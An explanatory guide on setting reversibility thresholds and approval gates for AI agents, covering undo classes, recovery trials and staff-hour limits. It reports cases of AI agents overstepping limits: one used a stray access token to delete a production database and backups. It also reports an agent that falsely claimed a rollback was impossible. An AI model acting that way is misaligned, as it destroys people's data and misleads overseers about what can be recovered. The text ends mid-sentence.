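# How to set reversibility thresholds for automated decisions

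## What makes an automated action practically irreversible

A reversibility threshold sets how hard an automated action can be to undo before a person must approve it. Organisations need these thresholds because software now makes and carries out many decisions without a person deciding each case. The decisions may come from fixed rules, a statistical model or an AI agent, which is an AI system that uses tools to take actions such as editing records, sending messages or making payments. Many organisations forbid automated systems to take irreversible actions without human approval but don't define "irreversible". Engineers then have to guess what the word covers when they configure a system, and auditors may later interpret it differently.

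Suppose an energy supplier's AI agent swaps two digits while correcting a bill, turning £140 into £410. If a clerk notices while the bill is still a draft, she can restore the saved copy, and nobody outside the company hears of it. If she notices only after the supplier has posted the bill and the customer has paid it by direct debit, restoring the saved copy corrects the record but doesn't return the money. Somebody has to refund £270, find out whether the payment caused an overdraft charge, correct the ledger and write to the customer to explain. If the customer missed a rent payment in the meantime, correcting the supplier's records won't undo that.

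The technical undo was identical in the two cases, so its existence is a poor guide to whether the supplier can put the whole situation right, and at what cost. An action is practically irreversible if undoing it costs more than the organisation has said it will accept, or if it leaves effects that the organisation cannot undo, even where a technical undo exists. Reversibility can also change over time. The undo route (the steps, permissions and saved data staff would use to reverse the action) worked fully until the customer paid. The payment closed the undo window, which is the period in which the route works.

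After that, the supplier's only remedy was compensation, a further action that makes up for the first without restoring the earlier state. The £270 refund is an example. Restoration returns the affected thing to its exact earlier state, as when the clerk restored the draft. An agent has far more freedom under a policy that counts refunds as reversals, so the policy has to specify whether they count.

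Reversibility is also separate from severity, the amount of harm an action does. If the agent wrongly notes that a household no longer relies on a home ventilator, someone could die in a power cut, but deleting the note takes seconds, provided somebody does so before the power fails. A letter that misspells a customer's name does almost no harm, but nobody can unsend it. If the supplier placed its approval gates (technical stops that hold an action until an authorised person accepts it) by reversibility alone, it would hold the letter and let the note through.

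### How current guidance uses the word

Published guidance on AI agents mostly explains irreversibility by example. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, version 1.5, 2026) and Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* both give the examples of sending a message, paying money and deleting data. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) covers similar ground. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) works from a formal definition instead and reaches some different answers.

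| Action | IMDA | Partnership on AI | OpenAI | Zhai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a message | Irreversible | Irreversible | Difficult or impossible to reverse (email) | Compensable, by sending a correction (email) |
| Paying money | Irreversible | Irreversible | A side effect to minimise; no class given | Irreversible once settled |
| Deleting data | Irreversible if permanent | Irreversible, as is overwriting | Difficult or impossible to reverse (a file) | Irreversible if the data is unique and has no backup |

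The disagreement over email comes from the difference between restoration and compensation. IMDA and Partnership on AI seem to treat email as irreversible because no one can make a recipient unread a message, while Zhai and colleagues accept a follow-up correction as good enough. A second letter can correct a wrong tariff quote from the invented supplier, but it does nothing if the supplier has sent a customer's new address to an abusive former partner. A single reversibility label for "sends letters" will therefore be wrong for some of what the agent sends.

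The conditions in the last column vary over time and between organisations. A pending payment can later settle, and the same delete command can be reversible in a company that has backed up the data but irreversible in one that has not. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the hypothetical example of an assistant that is asked to order ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake and buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user notices too late to get a refund that would have been available an hour or a day earlier.

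None of these classifications includes a number. IMDA comes closest to offering a test when it remarks that changes may be hard to reverse if they trigger downstream obligations, such as a contract or a sale. This fits the paid bill well, because it depends on what other people have done or must now do as a result of the action. But an organisation can't use it to determine how much obligation is too much. IMDA also mentions human approval for payments "above a predefined amount", but doesn't specify the amount. Partnership on AI counts actions through outside companies' software interfaces as reversible where they have "conditional reversibility", but doesn't specify the condition, which a deploying organisation would need to know.

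OpenAI says its models should favour steps that are easy to reverse, and should prefer an undo that the assistant can perform to one that needs further work from the user. It therefore ranks undos partly by the human effort they take, though it doesn't measure that effort. Before an irreversible step, OpenAI suggests precautions such as saving the earlier state and doing a trial run. In one of its examples, a user asks the assistant to delete six months of promotional email, and the assistant offers to archive the messages so the user can recover them. The guidance still stood in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) described it as a set of considerations to weigh against speed and effectiveness, "without pretending there is a single mechanical rule".

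That is a reasonable position for a company whose models work for millions of customers in settings it cannot foresee, but it is less persuasive for a supplier that knows the five things its agent does. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's corresponding document for the Claude models, helps to explain why. Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, but grants that rules make most sense when errors are severe enough that predictability and ease of checking become critical. (The "irrecoverable mistakes" in its opening pages are ones humanity might make in the transition to powerful AI, not billing errors.) By this reasoning, an approval gate on refunds looks like a good place for a rule, because staff need to predict which refunds the gate will hold and an auditor needs to confirm afterwards that it held them.

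Other guidance attaches consequences to irreversibility without defining it. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, from Amazon's cloud computing business AWS, divides agent actions into three tiers. Low-risk and reversible actions run autonomously, medium-risk actions proceed with notice to an operator, and high-risk or irreversible actions need explicit approval. An irreversible action therefore needs approval however small the stakes. But AWS gives no list of irreversible actions, no numerical threshold and no test for identifying them. If the invented supplier used IMDA's examples as its list, every letter would have to wait for a person, including the one with the misspelt name.

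The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for organisations that deploy agents, recommends stricter limits on irreversible actions and says that reversibility should affect what an agent is authorised to do. The passage gives no examples of irreversible actions and no numerical threshold. Elsewhere the World Economic Forum advises organisations to begin with work in which errors have small consequences and staff can reverse them "without lasting impact". That is closer to practical reversal than to technical undo, but someone still has to decide what counts as lasting. *AI Agents in Action* also warns against deciding too broadly, because frequent checkpoints may become routine approvals that nobody thinks about.

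Existing guidance covers severity somewhat better. Partnership on AI puts the stakes of an action in a separate table from reversibility. IMDA gives the example of Dayos, a Singapore company that replaced its IT helpdesk software with an AI agent. Dayos scored each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review at each step was realistic. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, are low in severity and fully reversible, and the agent handles them without an engineer. Another 30% are moderately severe and partly reversible, so an engineer must sign off. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

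Dayos scored severity and reversibility separately but then merged them into a single set of tiers, where each more severe tier is also less reversible. The ventilator note and the misspelt letter would not clearly fit any of these tiers. Dayos also places access requests in the lowest tier as fully reversible, which is questionable. An administrator can withdraw access granted by mistake, but cannot undo the disclosure of anything the wrong person has already read.

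### Cost as part of the definition

Zhai and colleagues come closest to a definition that an organisation could use, although they wrote it for another purpose. They study what happens when a user changes a request while an agent is halfway through it, and they sort actions by their effect on the world outside the agent:

- An *idempotent* action, in their usage, leaves that world unchanged. Reading a file is an example. (The word normally means only that repeating an action makes no further difference, which is also true of deleting a file, so "read-only" would be a safer name.)
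- A *reversible* action has an exact inverse. If *a* is the action and *a*⁻¹ its inverse, doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ amounts to doing nothing.
- A *compensable* action has no exact inverse, but some further step leaves matters in an acceptable state, as when a traveller cancels a ticket and pays a fee.
- An action is *irreversible* if "no compensation exists or its cost is prohibitive".

For an organisation, the last few words of the list matter most, because nearly every mistake can be remedied with enough money and staff time. Correcting one overpaid bill might take the invented supplier an hour. Correcting ten thousand at the same rate would take 10,000 hours, and the supplier may not have the staff to do it. Zhai and colleagues give no figure for "prohibitive", and probably couldn't, because it depends on who is paying and what else they need the money and staff for. Each organisation therefore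 has to set its own limit.

In their main theoretical result, they argue that once an agent has taken an irreversible action that conflicts with the user's revised request, nobody can satisfy that request in full. The proof assumes that no compensation exists at all. However, an action may have been classed as irreversible only because its remedy was too expensive, and someone with a larger budget could still carry out that remedy. For such an action, "impossible" means that somebody has decided not to spend the money. An organisation should know who made that decision and what the spending limit was.

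Zhai and colleagues also define a task's reversibility ratio as the number of available tools whose actions are read-only or exactly reversible, divided by the total number of available tools. If only account notes and account closures can be undone exactly among the supplier's five action types, the ratio is 2/5, or 0.4. The ratio is a quick way to see how exposed a system is, but it cannot serve as a threshold because it ignores how often the agent uses each tool and how serious a mistake with it would be. Their experiments used simulated tools that were already labeled for reversibility, so the results are evidence of how well an agent recovers from a change of plan, but not of whether the labels would be right in a real company.

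One practical conclusion from Zhai and colleagues does carry over. Because a more capable model cannot recall a delivered email or a settled payment, the way to lower these unavoidable costs is to change the tools or the order of work. For instance, the supplier could keep every corrected bill in draft for a day before posting it, which would give the same correction a longer undo window.

### Three ways to say how much is too much

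An organisation can replace "prohibitive" with tests its staff can apply. A staff-hours test classes a wrong action as practically irreversible if the estimated total staff time to find, correct, check and explain it exceeds a stated number of hours. An outside-party test is based on whether correcting the action would mean telling a person or organisation that it cannot instruct, such as a customer, a bank or a supplier. A regulatory test is based on whether the wrong action would have to be reported to a regulator.

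Each test identifies a different obstacle to reversal. The draft bill passes all of them because the repair takes minutes and nobody outside the company has seen the error. The paid bill might still pass a generous limit on repair hours, but correcting it involves the customer and the bank. A limit on hours is not enough by itself, because an apology for the letter that discloses an address takes ten minutes to write but does not undo the disclosure.

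The staff-hours test has the least outside support of the three. A search found no published standard that sets a number of hours. Any such figure, including those given for the invented supplier, is therefore illustrative, and an organisation has to justify its own.

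## Listing the actions and testing how each can be undone

Before an organisation can apply any of these tests, it needs a list of what its system can do, and some evidence of what happens when staff try to undo each item. The work has four steps:

1. List every action that the system's permissions allow, including actions nobody intends it to take.
2. Split an action into separate entries wherever its arguments (the details that go with a command, such as an amount or a recipient) change how staff would undo it.
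3. For each entry, write down the undo route, who has the authority to use it, and its undo window.
4. Run the undo route and see what comes back.

An undo route usually looks sound when written down, so it is easy to stop after the third step. The undo route at PocketOS, a software company, looked sound until April 2026.

### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records, and it hosted its database with Railway. On Friday 24 April, an AI coding agent (Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers test changes away from live data. The company's founder, Jeremy Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent ran into a credential mismatch, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a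 Railway storage volume. The command took about nine seconds and removed the live database along with the backups on the same volume.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he had no idea it could also delete volumes. A list of what PocketOS meant the token to do would have included only domain changes. Crane complains that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies for Railway that customers could already limit a token to one project or environment. He concedes, though, that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest path produced a broader token than the job needed.

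In theory, PocketOS could undo the deletion by restoring the latest backup, but the deletion had destroyed that backup too. Railway's documentation had warned of this, and its *Backups* page still included the warning in November 2026: "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." The newest copy PocketOS could find on its own was three months old. One trial deletion on a spare volume would have exposed the problem.

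The undo window also depended on how the command arrived. Someone who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while the same deletion through the API (the interface that programs use) took effect at once. Abdelwahab reports that Railway has since given API deletions the same 48 hours and now delays deleting backups as well.

PocketOS lost its data on Friday afternoon and got it back on Sunday. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported for ABC News that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the restoration took 30 minutes from when they connected. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* says the recovery took two days.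 Both figures can be right if the 30 minutes cover only the restoration and the two days are counted from the deletion.

Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data", and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full". Both descriptions seem to rest on the two companies' statements. Cooper told ABC News that Railway keeps disaster backups as well as the ones its customers set up. Abdelwahab adds that the disaster backups are off-site, but he doesn't specify which copy Railway used.

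The deletion was technically reversible all along, but PocketOS didn't know about the recovery route and couldn't use it. Meanwhile, the company had gone back to its three-month-old copy, and Crane spent the Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while their customers arrived to collect cars. A useful inventory entry would have recorded that only Railway's staff could reach the surviving copy, and that nobody had agreed how fast they would do it. An entry that listed only the existence of backups would have been accurate but wouldn't have helped the rental firms.

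The rescue is also weak evidence that other deletions at the same company can be undone. A customer who had deleted data from inside a live database asked for the same disaster recovery in a thread on Railway's support forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. Someone replied that the two cases were "very different" because PocketOS's agent had deleted a whole volume, and Railway keeps safeguards for that kind of event. Two commands may therefore need separate entries even if both destroy a company's records.

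### Listing and splitting

The list should start from the credentials, since a design document describes only what the builders intended the agent to do. For each account, token or key the agent can reach, someone writes down every operation it permits. That includes credentials in files the agent can read but has no reason to open, which is where PocketOS's agent found the token. The invented energy supplier intends its agent to do five things, but suppose the agent's billing login also lets it merge customer records and export the customer list. Both belong on the list of actions. The easiest way to deal with them is to remove the permissions, so that nobody has to work out how to undo them.

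If an operation is available through two interfaces, the list needs an entry for each. PocketOS's staff could have tested volume deletion in the dashboard and seen the 48-hour window work without learning what would happen when the agent deleted a volume through the API.

The next step is to separate actions that share a tool. The supplier's agent may use the same tool to save a letter as a draft and to send it, with a single setting to tell the two apart. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) describes a classification scheme for agent tools that handles this with rules about arguments. Each tool starts in the class that fits its broadest effect. A rule can then lower the class for a narrower use, but a command with missing or unrecognised details stays in the higher class.

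They advise writing such a rule as a precise description of the safe case, because searching for obvious signs of danger can miss less obvious ones. For example, a database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that does more, so the opening word doesn't establish that the command is harmless.

The same caution applies to the invented supplier's letters. "Status is draft" is not a safe description if a nightly job prints every draft older than a day, so the entry has to describe what the company does with a draft as well as what the agent does. Entries can be split indefinitely, and a reasonable place to stop is where two cases share the same undo route, the same people and the same time window. Refunds of £20 and £25 can share an entry, but a credit to the customer's energy account and a payment to their bank probably can't, because the supplier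 controls only the energy account.

### Five classes of undo

A common vocabulary makes the entries easier to compare. Waghmare and Sufi use five classes, R0 to R4, and suggest how much freedom an agent should have in each.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state that no outsider has seen change | Act, then notify |
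| R2, compensable | A known further step that reaches an acceptable equivalent, at a cost that is limited and possible to know | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unlimited effort; also covers changes to access, credentials, availability or physical things | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | No adequate remedy, as with disclosure or unrecoverable destruction | Never act autonomously |

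If an action has several effects, the hardest one to undo decides its class, and a tool that nobody has classified counts as irreversible.

Waghmare and Sufi's scheme mostly resembles the one from Zhai and colleagues, which also separates exact reversal from compensation. Its main addition is R3, which depends partly on who has to carry out the recovery. In hindsight, PocketOS's deletion fits R3, because the data survived but only Railway could restore it. In both schemes, the compensable class depends on cost, but neither gives a figure for it.

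The restorable class is the most important one to get right, since an agent may act in it and tell somebody afterwards. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for it, all of which must hold:

- Somebody or something has recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
- Whoever is acting already has the authority to write that state back, without needing another person to step in.
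- No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log (a record of who changed what, and when) can meet the first condition without meeting the other two. The invented supplier's log might still contain the correct figure of £140 after the agent has posted a bill for £410. But the log doesn't give the agent permission to reopen the bill, and it doesn't stop the customer from paying.

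The second condition requires the supplier to choose whose authority counts, which an organisation could easily overlook. If the supplier judges authority from the agent's position, a draft bill that only a clerk can restore is hard to recover, because a human has to do it. The same draft is restorable from the billing department's position. Either choice is valid, but the supplier has to record it in the inventory. The department seems the more natural choice for a company that wants to know whether its own staff can correct a mistake, provided the clerks' time counts towards the cost.

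An organisation can sometimes move an action into the restorable class by saving a copy first. Under Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, the organisation must declare what it will save, how it will restore the copy and how long it will keep the copy. The system must also confirm that the copy exists before the action runs. If the copy fails, the action returns to its original class. Saving a copy can't lower the class of a disclosure, because anyone who has seen a customer's address may still know it.

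Waghmare and Sufi's scheme is less clear about notifications. They class deliberately sending content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message later. But if a change triggers a notification only as a side effect, they class it by how well the change itself can be reversed. Suppose the invented supplier's system emails customers whenever it closes their accounts. One reviewer could call the closure restorable because staff can reopen the account, while another could call it irreversible because of the email. Waghmare and Sufi list this ambiguity among their scheme's limitations. An organisation can avoid the disagreement by recording the action as "closes account and emails customer", so that nobody overlooks the email.

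### Why borrowed labels are only a first guess

A company that uses common software could skip most of this work by copying classifications from a registry that Waghmare and Sufi have published. The registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI systems to other software.

The registry lists 333 of the tools as having no effect, 31 as restorable, 18 as compensable, 39 as hard to recover and 115 as irreversible. Of the 203 tools that change something, more than half are classed as irreversible and about 15% as restorable. These are draft judgements made with AI assistance, so the counts are more reliable as a description of the registry than of how reversible the tools' effects are in practice.

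Toolmakers also supply their own labels. MCP lets them mark a tool as read-only, destructive or reaching outside systems, though under the standard, these marks should not be trusted unless their source is trustworthy. Waghmare and Sufi translated the marks into their five classes and could compare the two sets of labels for 481 tools. The labels differed for 118 tools (24.5%). The toolmakers' marks led to a stricter class in 85 cases and a looser one in 33.

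Part of the mismatch comes from the translation, since no combination of the toolmakers' marks produces "compensable", so all 13 tools with that label in the registry counted as disagreements. But the choice of labels does affect which actions wait for a person. If an organisation required approval for everything from compensable upwards, the choice would determine whether 61 of the tools needed approval. Twenty would need it only under the registry's labels, and 41 only under the toolmakers' marks. The comparison doesn't show which label is right for any of them.

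Their own review gives another reason for caution. Sufi, one of the two authors, reviewed 150 of the registry's tools with AI help and rated 148, leaving two undecided for lack of evidence. His ratings matched the registry for 75 tools, were higher (harder to undo) for 67 and lower for six. Agreement was lowest for the 31 tools that the registry classes as restorable. Sufi kept one in that class, moved 15 to compensable and ten to hard to recover, and judged five irreversible. If his ratings are right, an organisation that copied the registry would let agents act first and notify later with 30 tools that don't qualify as restorable.

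It isn't clear that his ratings are right, though. For 139 of the 148 tools, he approved, in batches, ratings that an AI system had proposed. At least one was wrong. The AI system rated a browser search tool as having no effect and missed an option that saves the output to a file. *Can You Undo It?* is also a preprint from a single company, Two Much Labs in Singapore, which publishes the scheme the paper evaluates. The paper discloses this and doesn't present the 50.7% match as a measure of accuracy.

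The reported causes of disagreement are more useful than the percentage. The reviewer and the registry made different assumptions about whether outsiders would see a change, who could carry out a recovery, and whether to allow for things going wrong. A company can answer those questions for its own systems, but a public registry has to guess. Borrowed labels can still save time, especially for identifying tools that only read data, but a company should write each label's assumptions beside it before relying on it.

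### Running the undo

Waghmare and Sufi also ran recovery experiments, using made-up data on their own machines, which are probably the most valuable part of the paper for anyone planning a test. In the simplest experiment, an agent edits a text file, a person may or may not edit it afterwards, and someone then tries to remove the agent's edit. They tried three methods on four versions of the file, and the results were the same for all four.

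| After the agent's edit | Put back the whole saved file | Put it back only if nobody has edited since | Merge, removing only the agent's edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the file | Restored | Restored | Restored |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's work lost | Stops, keeps colleague's work | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work kept |
| A colleague edits the same line | Colleague's work lost | Stops, keeps colleague's work | Stops, keeps colleague's work |

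The results in the column for putting back the whole file should worry anyone who relies on backups. In each case, the method returned the file to its starting state, byte for byte. Where a colleague had been working on the file in the meantime, this erased their changes. A test that only compared the result with the original would have passed all three rows.

Restoring an earlier version of a record can erase correct entries made since, which could hurt somebody. Suppose the invented supplier's agent puts a wrong note on a household's account on Monday, and on Tuesday a clerk records on the same account that someone there has started using a home ventilator. On Wednesday a colleague spots Monday's error and restores the version saved before it. This removes the wrong note, but it also removes the entry about the ventilator. Deleting only the wrong note would have been safer.

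The same thing happened in a test with SQLite, a small database program. A tool created a table, and then somebody else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but destroyed the new row. In another trial, the tool changed a value and saved the change immediately, so the database's rollback command could not undo it.

A conditional correction worked better. The experimenters saved the old value beforehand and wrote a reversal that would run only if the row had not changed again. The reversal left later edits to other rows alone and did nothing if somebody had since edited the same row. For the supplier's bill, the equivalent instruction is to change £410 back to £140 only if the amount is still £410.

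In experiments with Git, which programmers use to keep successive versions of their files, Waghmare and Sufi tested an undo that steps back by one saved version, or commit. It worked when the agent's commit was the latest. If another contributor had added a commit since, the undo removed that commit from the top of the history and left the agent's in place, though the contributor's file was still on the disk. The undo also failed to restore everything when the commit completed a merge of two lines of work, even though the registry classed the tool as restorable without conditions.

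The 16 Git and SQLite scenarios were chosen to probe particular claims, and each used only two versions of the text. They therefore show that these failures can happen, but not how often. One observed failure still disproves a label guaranteeing restoration every time.

Whether an action can be undone sometimes depends on software that nobody thought of as part of the undo route. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into a web form, closed the tab and tried to recover the text. The browser's command for reopening a closed tab restored all the unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium 158 and Firefox 160, but none of it in Safari 18.5. Opening the page again from its address restored none of it in any of the three browsers. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor was lost with either method. A form that saved a local copy at every keystroke recovered everything in all three browsers.

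They controlled the browsers in different ways, so the browser itself may not explain the whole difference. Either way, the inventory can't list a single answer for whether closing a browser tab can be undone. An engineer who tests the recovery in Chromium learns little about what will happen to call-centre staff who use Safari. The test should run on the software, settings and accounts that people will have when they need to undo the action.

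The invented supplier could reasonably test one entry by setting up a test account and having the agent take the action with its real permissions. A colleague then makes a legitimate change to the same account. Next, the person named in the entry tries to undo the agent's action, following only the written steps and using only their normal access. The testers check whether the agent's change is gone, whether the colleague's change survived, and whether anything remains elsewhere, such as a letter in the print queue. They also record how long the undo took.

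Some undo methods can't be rehearsed in full. Railway, for example, restores a backup only into the project and environment it came from, so a team can't practise by loading live data into staging. The team can review a restore before it takes effect, and rehearsing up to that point is still useful as long as the entry records where the rehearsal stopped.

### When the agent says there is no undo

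An untested assumption can also make an action seem harder to undo than it is. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was building software with a coding agent from the company Replit when the agent deleted his production database. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin then posted, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work" (LatestLY, 2025). According to Fortune (2025), he recovered the data manually and suspected that the agent had either invented its answer or lacked information about its recovery options. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the company had backups and, in a statement quoted by The Stack, described "a one-click restore for your entire project state".

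Lemkin lost less than he feared because he didn't take the agent's word for it. Somebody who did might have spent days rebuilding data that was still there, or waited until the undo window closed and made the false statement true. An AI agent can produce a confident sentence about recovery whether or not it has any information about the backups, so asking it is no substitute for a trial. This applies equally to reassuring answers. After the deletion at PocketOS, the agent there produced an explanation that it had guessed the command would affect only staging. (That explanation is not strong evidence of what went on inside the model, but the command did reach live data.)

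The Replit case also shows why the inventory has to be easy to find in an emergency. If Lemkin had had a page listing the restore command and the date of its last successful test, the agent's claim would have mattered much less.

### How long the undo lasts

Software companies publish many of their undo windows, which makes this part of an entry fairly easy to fill in:

- Railway holds deleted volumes for 48 hours. It keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly backups for 27 and monthly backups for 89, where the customer has scheduled them.
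- DBOS's *Database Application Disaster Recovery Made Easy* offers to restore a database to any past moment within the customer's retention period, which is 24 hours for free users.
- AWS makes customers wait between 7 and 30 days before it deletes an encryption key from its key management service, and they can cancel during the wait.

An undo route works only if staff notice the mistake and finish reversing it before the published window closes. If *w* is the length of the window, *d* the time until somebody notices and *r* the time the undo takes, this means *d* + *r* ≤ *w*. Suppose the invented supplier keeps corrected bills in draft for 24 hours but normally learns of billing errors ten days later, when a customer sees the payment leave their bank. The draft period won't help with those errors unless a person or an automatic check reviews the drafts within the day.

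AWS disables an encryption key as soon as the customer schedules its deletion, so anything that still depends on the key stops working while there is time to cancel. If the key kept working during the delay, the mistake would stay hidden until the key was deleted. The supplier could likewise suspend dormant accounts for 30 days before closing them, so that a customer who still uses one finds out and complains in time.

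Backups with longer undo windows can also restore less. Suppose a Railway customer has all three backup schedules running and discovers an error in a record 20 days after it happened. The daily backups from before the error have expired. The best remaining copy is a weekly one, between 20 and 27 days old, and restoring it whole would discard everything staff have done since. Railway keeps the old volume after a restore, so somebody could copy the newer work across by hand. The data is still recoverable, but no longer with a single click, and an entry that reads "undo window: 27 days" doesn't show the extra work.

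Undo windows also change when a vendor changes its product, as Railway's did in the week of the PocketOS deletion. That change helped customers, but another might not, so the entry should include the source of its figure.

Put together, part of the invented supplier's inventory might look like this. Every detail in it is made up, including the test results.

| Entry | Undo route | Who may use it | Undo window | What the trial found |
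|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds an account note | Delete that note | Any clerk | Until somebody acts on the note | Worked; later notes survived |
| Corrects a bill, still in draft | Restore the saved copy | Billing clerk | 24 hours | Bill restored, but a colleague's newer meter reading was lost |
| Corrects a bill, posted and paid | Refund and new bill | Billing clerk, with finance | None for exact restoration | Money returned; records corrected in two systems |
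| Pays a refund to a bank account | Ask the customer to send it back | Nobody at the supplier | None the supplier controls | No trial possible without a customer |
| Sends a letter, still in the print queue | Cancel the print job | Post-room staff | Until the 5 p.m. collection | Worked at 3 p.m.; at 4:45 nobody with access was there |
| Closes a dormant account | Reopen it | Account manager | 30 days | Account reopened; the direct debit did not come back |

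Before the trials, the supplier would probably have classed both the draft bill and the account closure as restorable. The draft bill trial revealed a fault that the supplier can fix by changing the restore step to leave newer readings unchanged. The account closure trial showed that the customer would have to set up the direct debit again after the account is reopened, so closure does not meet the conditions for exact restoration.

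No trial has shown that the refund can be undone. It is prudent to count it as irreversible until there is evidence that it isn't, as Waghmare and Sufi do with unclassified tools. Some customers would no doubt return an overpayment if the supplier asked, but the supplier can't list that as a way to undo the refund until it knows how many do.

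## Setting a limit in staff-hours

Testing an undo route shows whether it works and, if somebody times everyone involved, how many staff-hours it takes. An action needs approval if undoing it takes more staff-hours than the limit. An action with no working undo route needs approval whatever the limit is, because a failed test may take fewer staff-hours than the limit.

### What to count

Staff-hours to reverse means all the human working time needed to find a wrong action, work out what happened, correct it, check the correction and explain it. For a single bill that a customer has already overpaid, the invented supplier's count might look like this:

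| Work | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Finding: a clerk takes the customer's call and locates the bill | 10 |
| Diagnosis: the clerk compares the bill with the meter reading and spots the swapped digits | 10 |
| Correction: the clerk issues a refund and a new bill | 15 |
| Checking: a colleague in finance confirms that both systems agree | 10 |
| Explaining: the clerk writes to the customer and answers the reply | 15 |

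The total is an hour, but a supplier that timed only the correction would record 15 minutes. This mistake is easy to make because the correction is the part an undo trial tests most directly.

Staff-hours also differ from elapsed time. Continuity planners, who prepare organisations for fires, floods and computer failures, set a recovery time objective for each service, which is the longest it may stay down. Software teams similarly measure how long they take to recover from a release that breaks something. Both figures relate to how long customers wait, and neither includes the number of people who had to stop their other work.

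The staff-hours a reversal takes can differ greatly from the time that passes before it is complete. Google's *Being On-Call*, a chapter on how the company's engineers take turns dealing with outages, gives the example of a service that must be available 99.99% of the time, which allows about 13 minutes of downtime a quarter. Google's engineers also found that an average incident takes six hours of work, including finding the root cause, fixing the bugs and writing up what happened. A team could therefore restore a service within 13 minutes and still spend most of a working day on the incident. By contrast, a refund that takes five days to pass through the banking system may need only a few minutes of staff time.

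An organisation needs to measure a repair in both clock time and staff-hours. Clock time determines whether staff can act before an undo window closes and how long a customer goes without the money. Staff-hours determine whether the organisation has enough staff to make the repair.

Money is a third measure, and it depends heavily on what the accountant includes. Safari Books Online's *What Did That Incident Cost?*, a chapter from a handbook for incident-response teams, suggests totalling the wages of everyone who couldn't work, the value of stolen information, or the hours and salaries of the people who responded. Counting hours avoids that choice, but it leaves out every loss except labour. If the supplier's agent pays £50,000 into the wrong bank account, staff might spend only an hour asking for it back. The supplier therefore needs a separate limit on payments.

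### Choosing the limit by capacity

One way to set the limit is to work out how many hours a team could lose before it fell behind on its other work. Suppose the invented supplier's billing team has six clerks who each work 35 hours a week, for a total of 210 hours. Billing deadlines and complaints take 180 of those hours, and holidays and illness take another 10. The manager reserves 4 hours for mistakes unrelated to the agent, which leaves 16. The limit is then 16 hours per clean-up if the agent causes about one a week, or 8 hours if it causes two.

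Google uses the same division to work out how many incidents an engineer can handle per shift. An incident takes about six hours on average, so an engineer on a 12-hour shift should handle at most two. *On-Call*, a later Google chapter, keeps that target. Google also caps purely operational work at 50% of these engineers' time, so that they still have time for projects that would prevent future outages. The six-hour average comes from Google's own outages, so the supplier can use the method but needs its own average.

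US government agencies apply a capacity test without any hours in it. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, require a federal agency that reports a security incident to estimate the time and resources it needs to recover. CISA provides four levels:

- *Regular*: the agency can predict the recovery time with the resources it has.
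- *Supplemented*: the agency can predict the time, but needs more resources.
- *Extended*: nobody can predict the time, and the agency needs outside help.
- *Not recoverable*: recovery is impossible, for instance because somebody has published stolen data.

The supplier's 16 hours would fall roughly on the line between regular and supplemented. Companies that do count hours could take a rule from the extended level and treat an action as over the limit if staff can't estimate how long it would take to reverse.

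A capacity limit is easy to explain to the staff who will do the repairs. It could also serve as the advance budget that Waghmare and Sufi allow for compensable actions. Its main fault is that it depends on team size. A supplier with 200 clerks might be able to spare 500 hours a week, and could then let its agent make mistakes that take far more work to repair, without protecting each customer any better. Spare capacity also doesn't show whether a review would have been worth its cost.

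### Choosing the limit by break-even

The other method compares the cost of reviewing every action with the cost of repairing the mistakes that a review would have caught. Review pays for itself when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *q* is the chance that a reviewer catches a wrong one, *L* is the number of staff-hours needed to reverse it, and *c* is the number of staff-hours each review takes. Dividing both sides by *p* × *q* gives the limit, *L* > *c* / (*p* × *q*).

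Suppose 1% of the supplier's bill corrections are wrong, a reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones, and each review takes six minutes. Reviewing 1,000 corrections then takes 100 hours. Ten of the corrections are wrong and the reviewer catches six, so the review is worthwhile only if each catch saves more than 100 / 6, or about 16.7, hours. Any action that would take longer than that to reverse should go to a reviewer first.

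This is close to the 16 hours from the capacity method only because both sets of figures are invented. The break-even limit moves a great deal when its inputs change:

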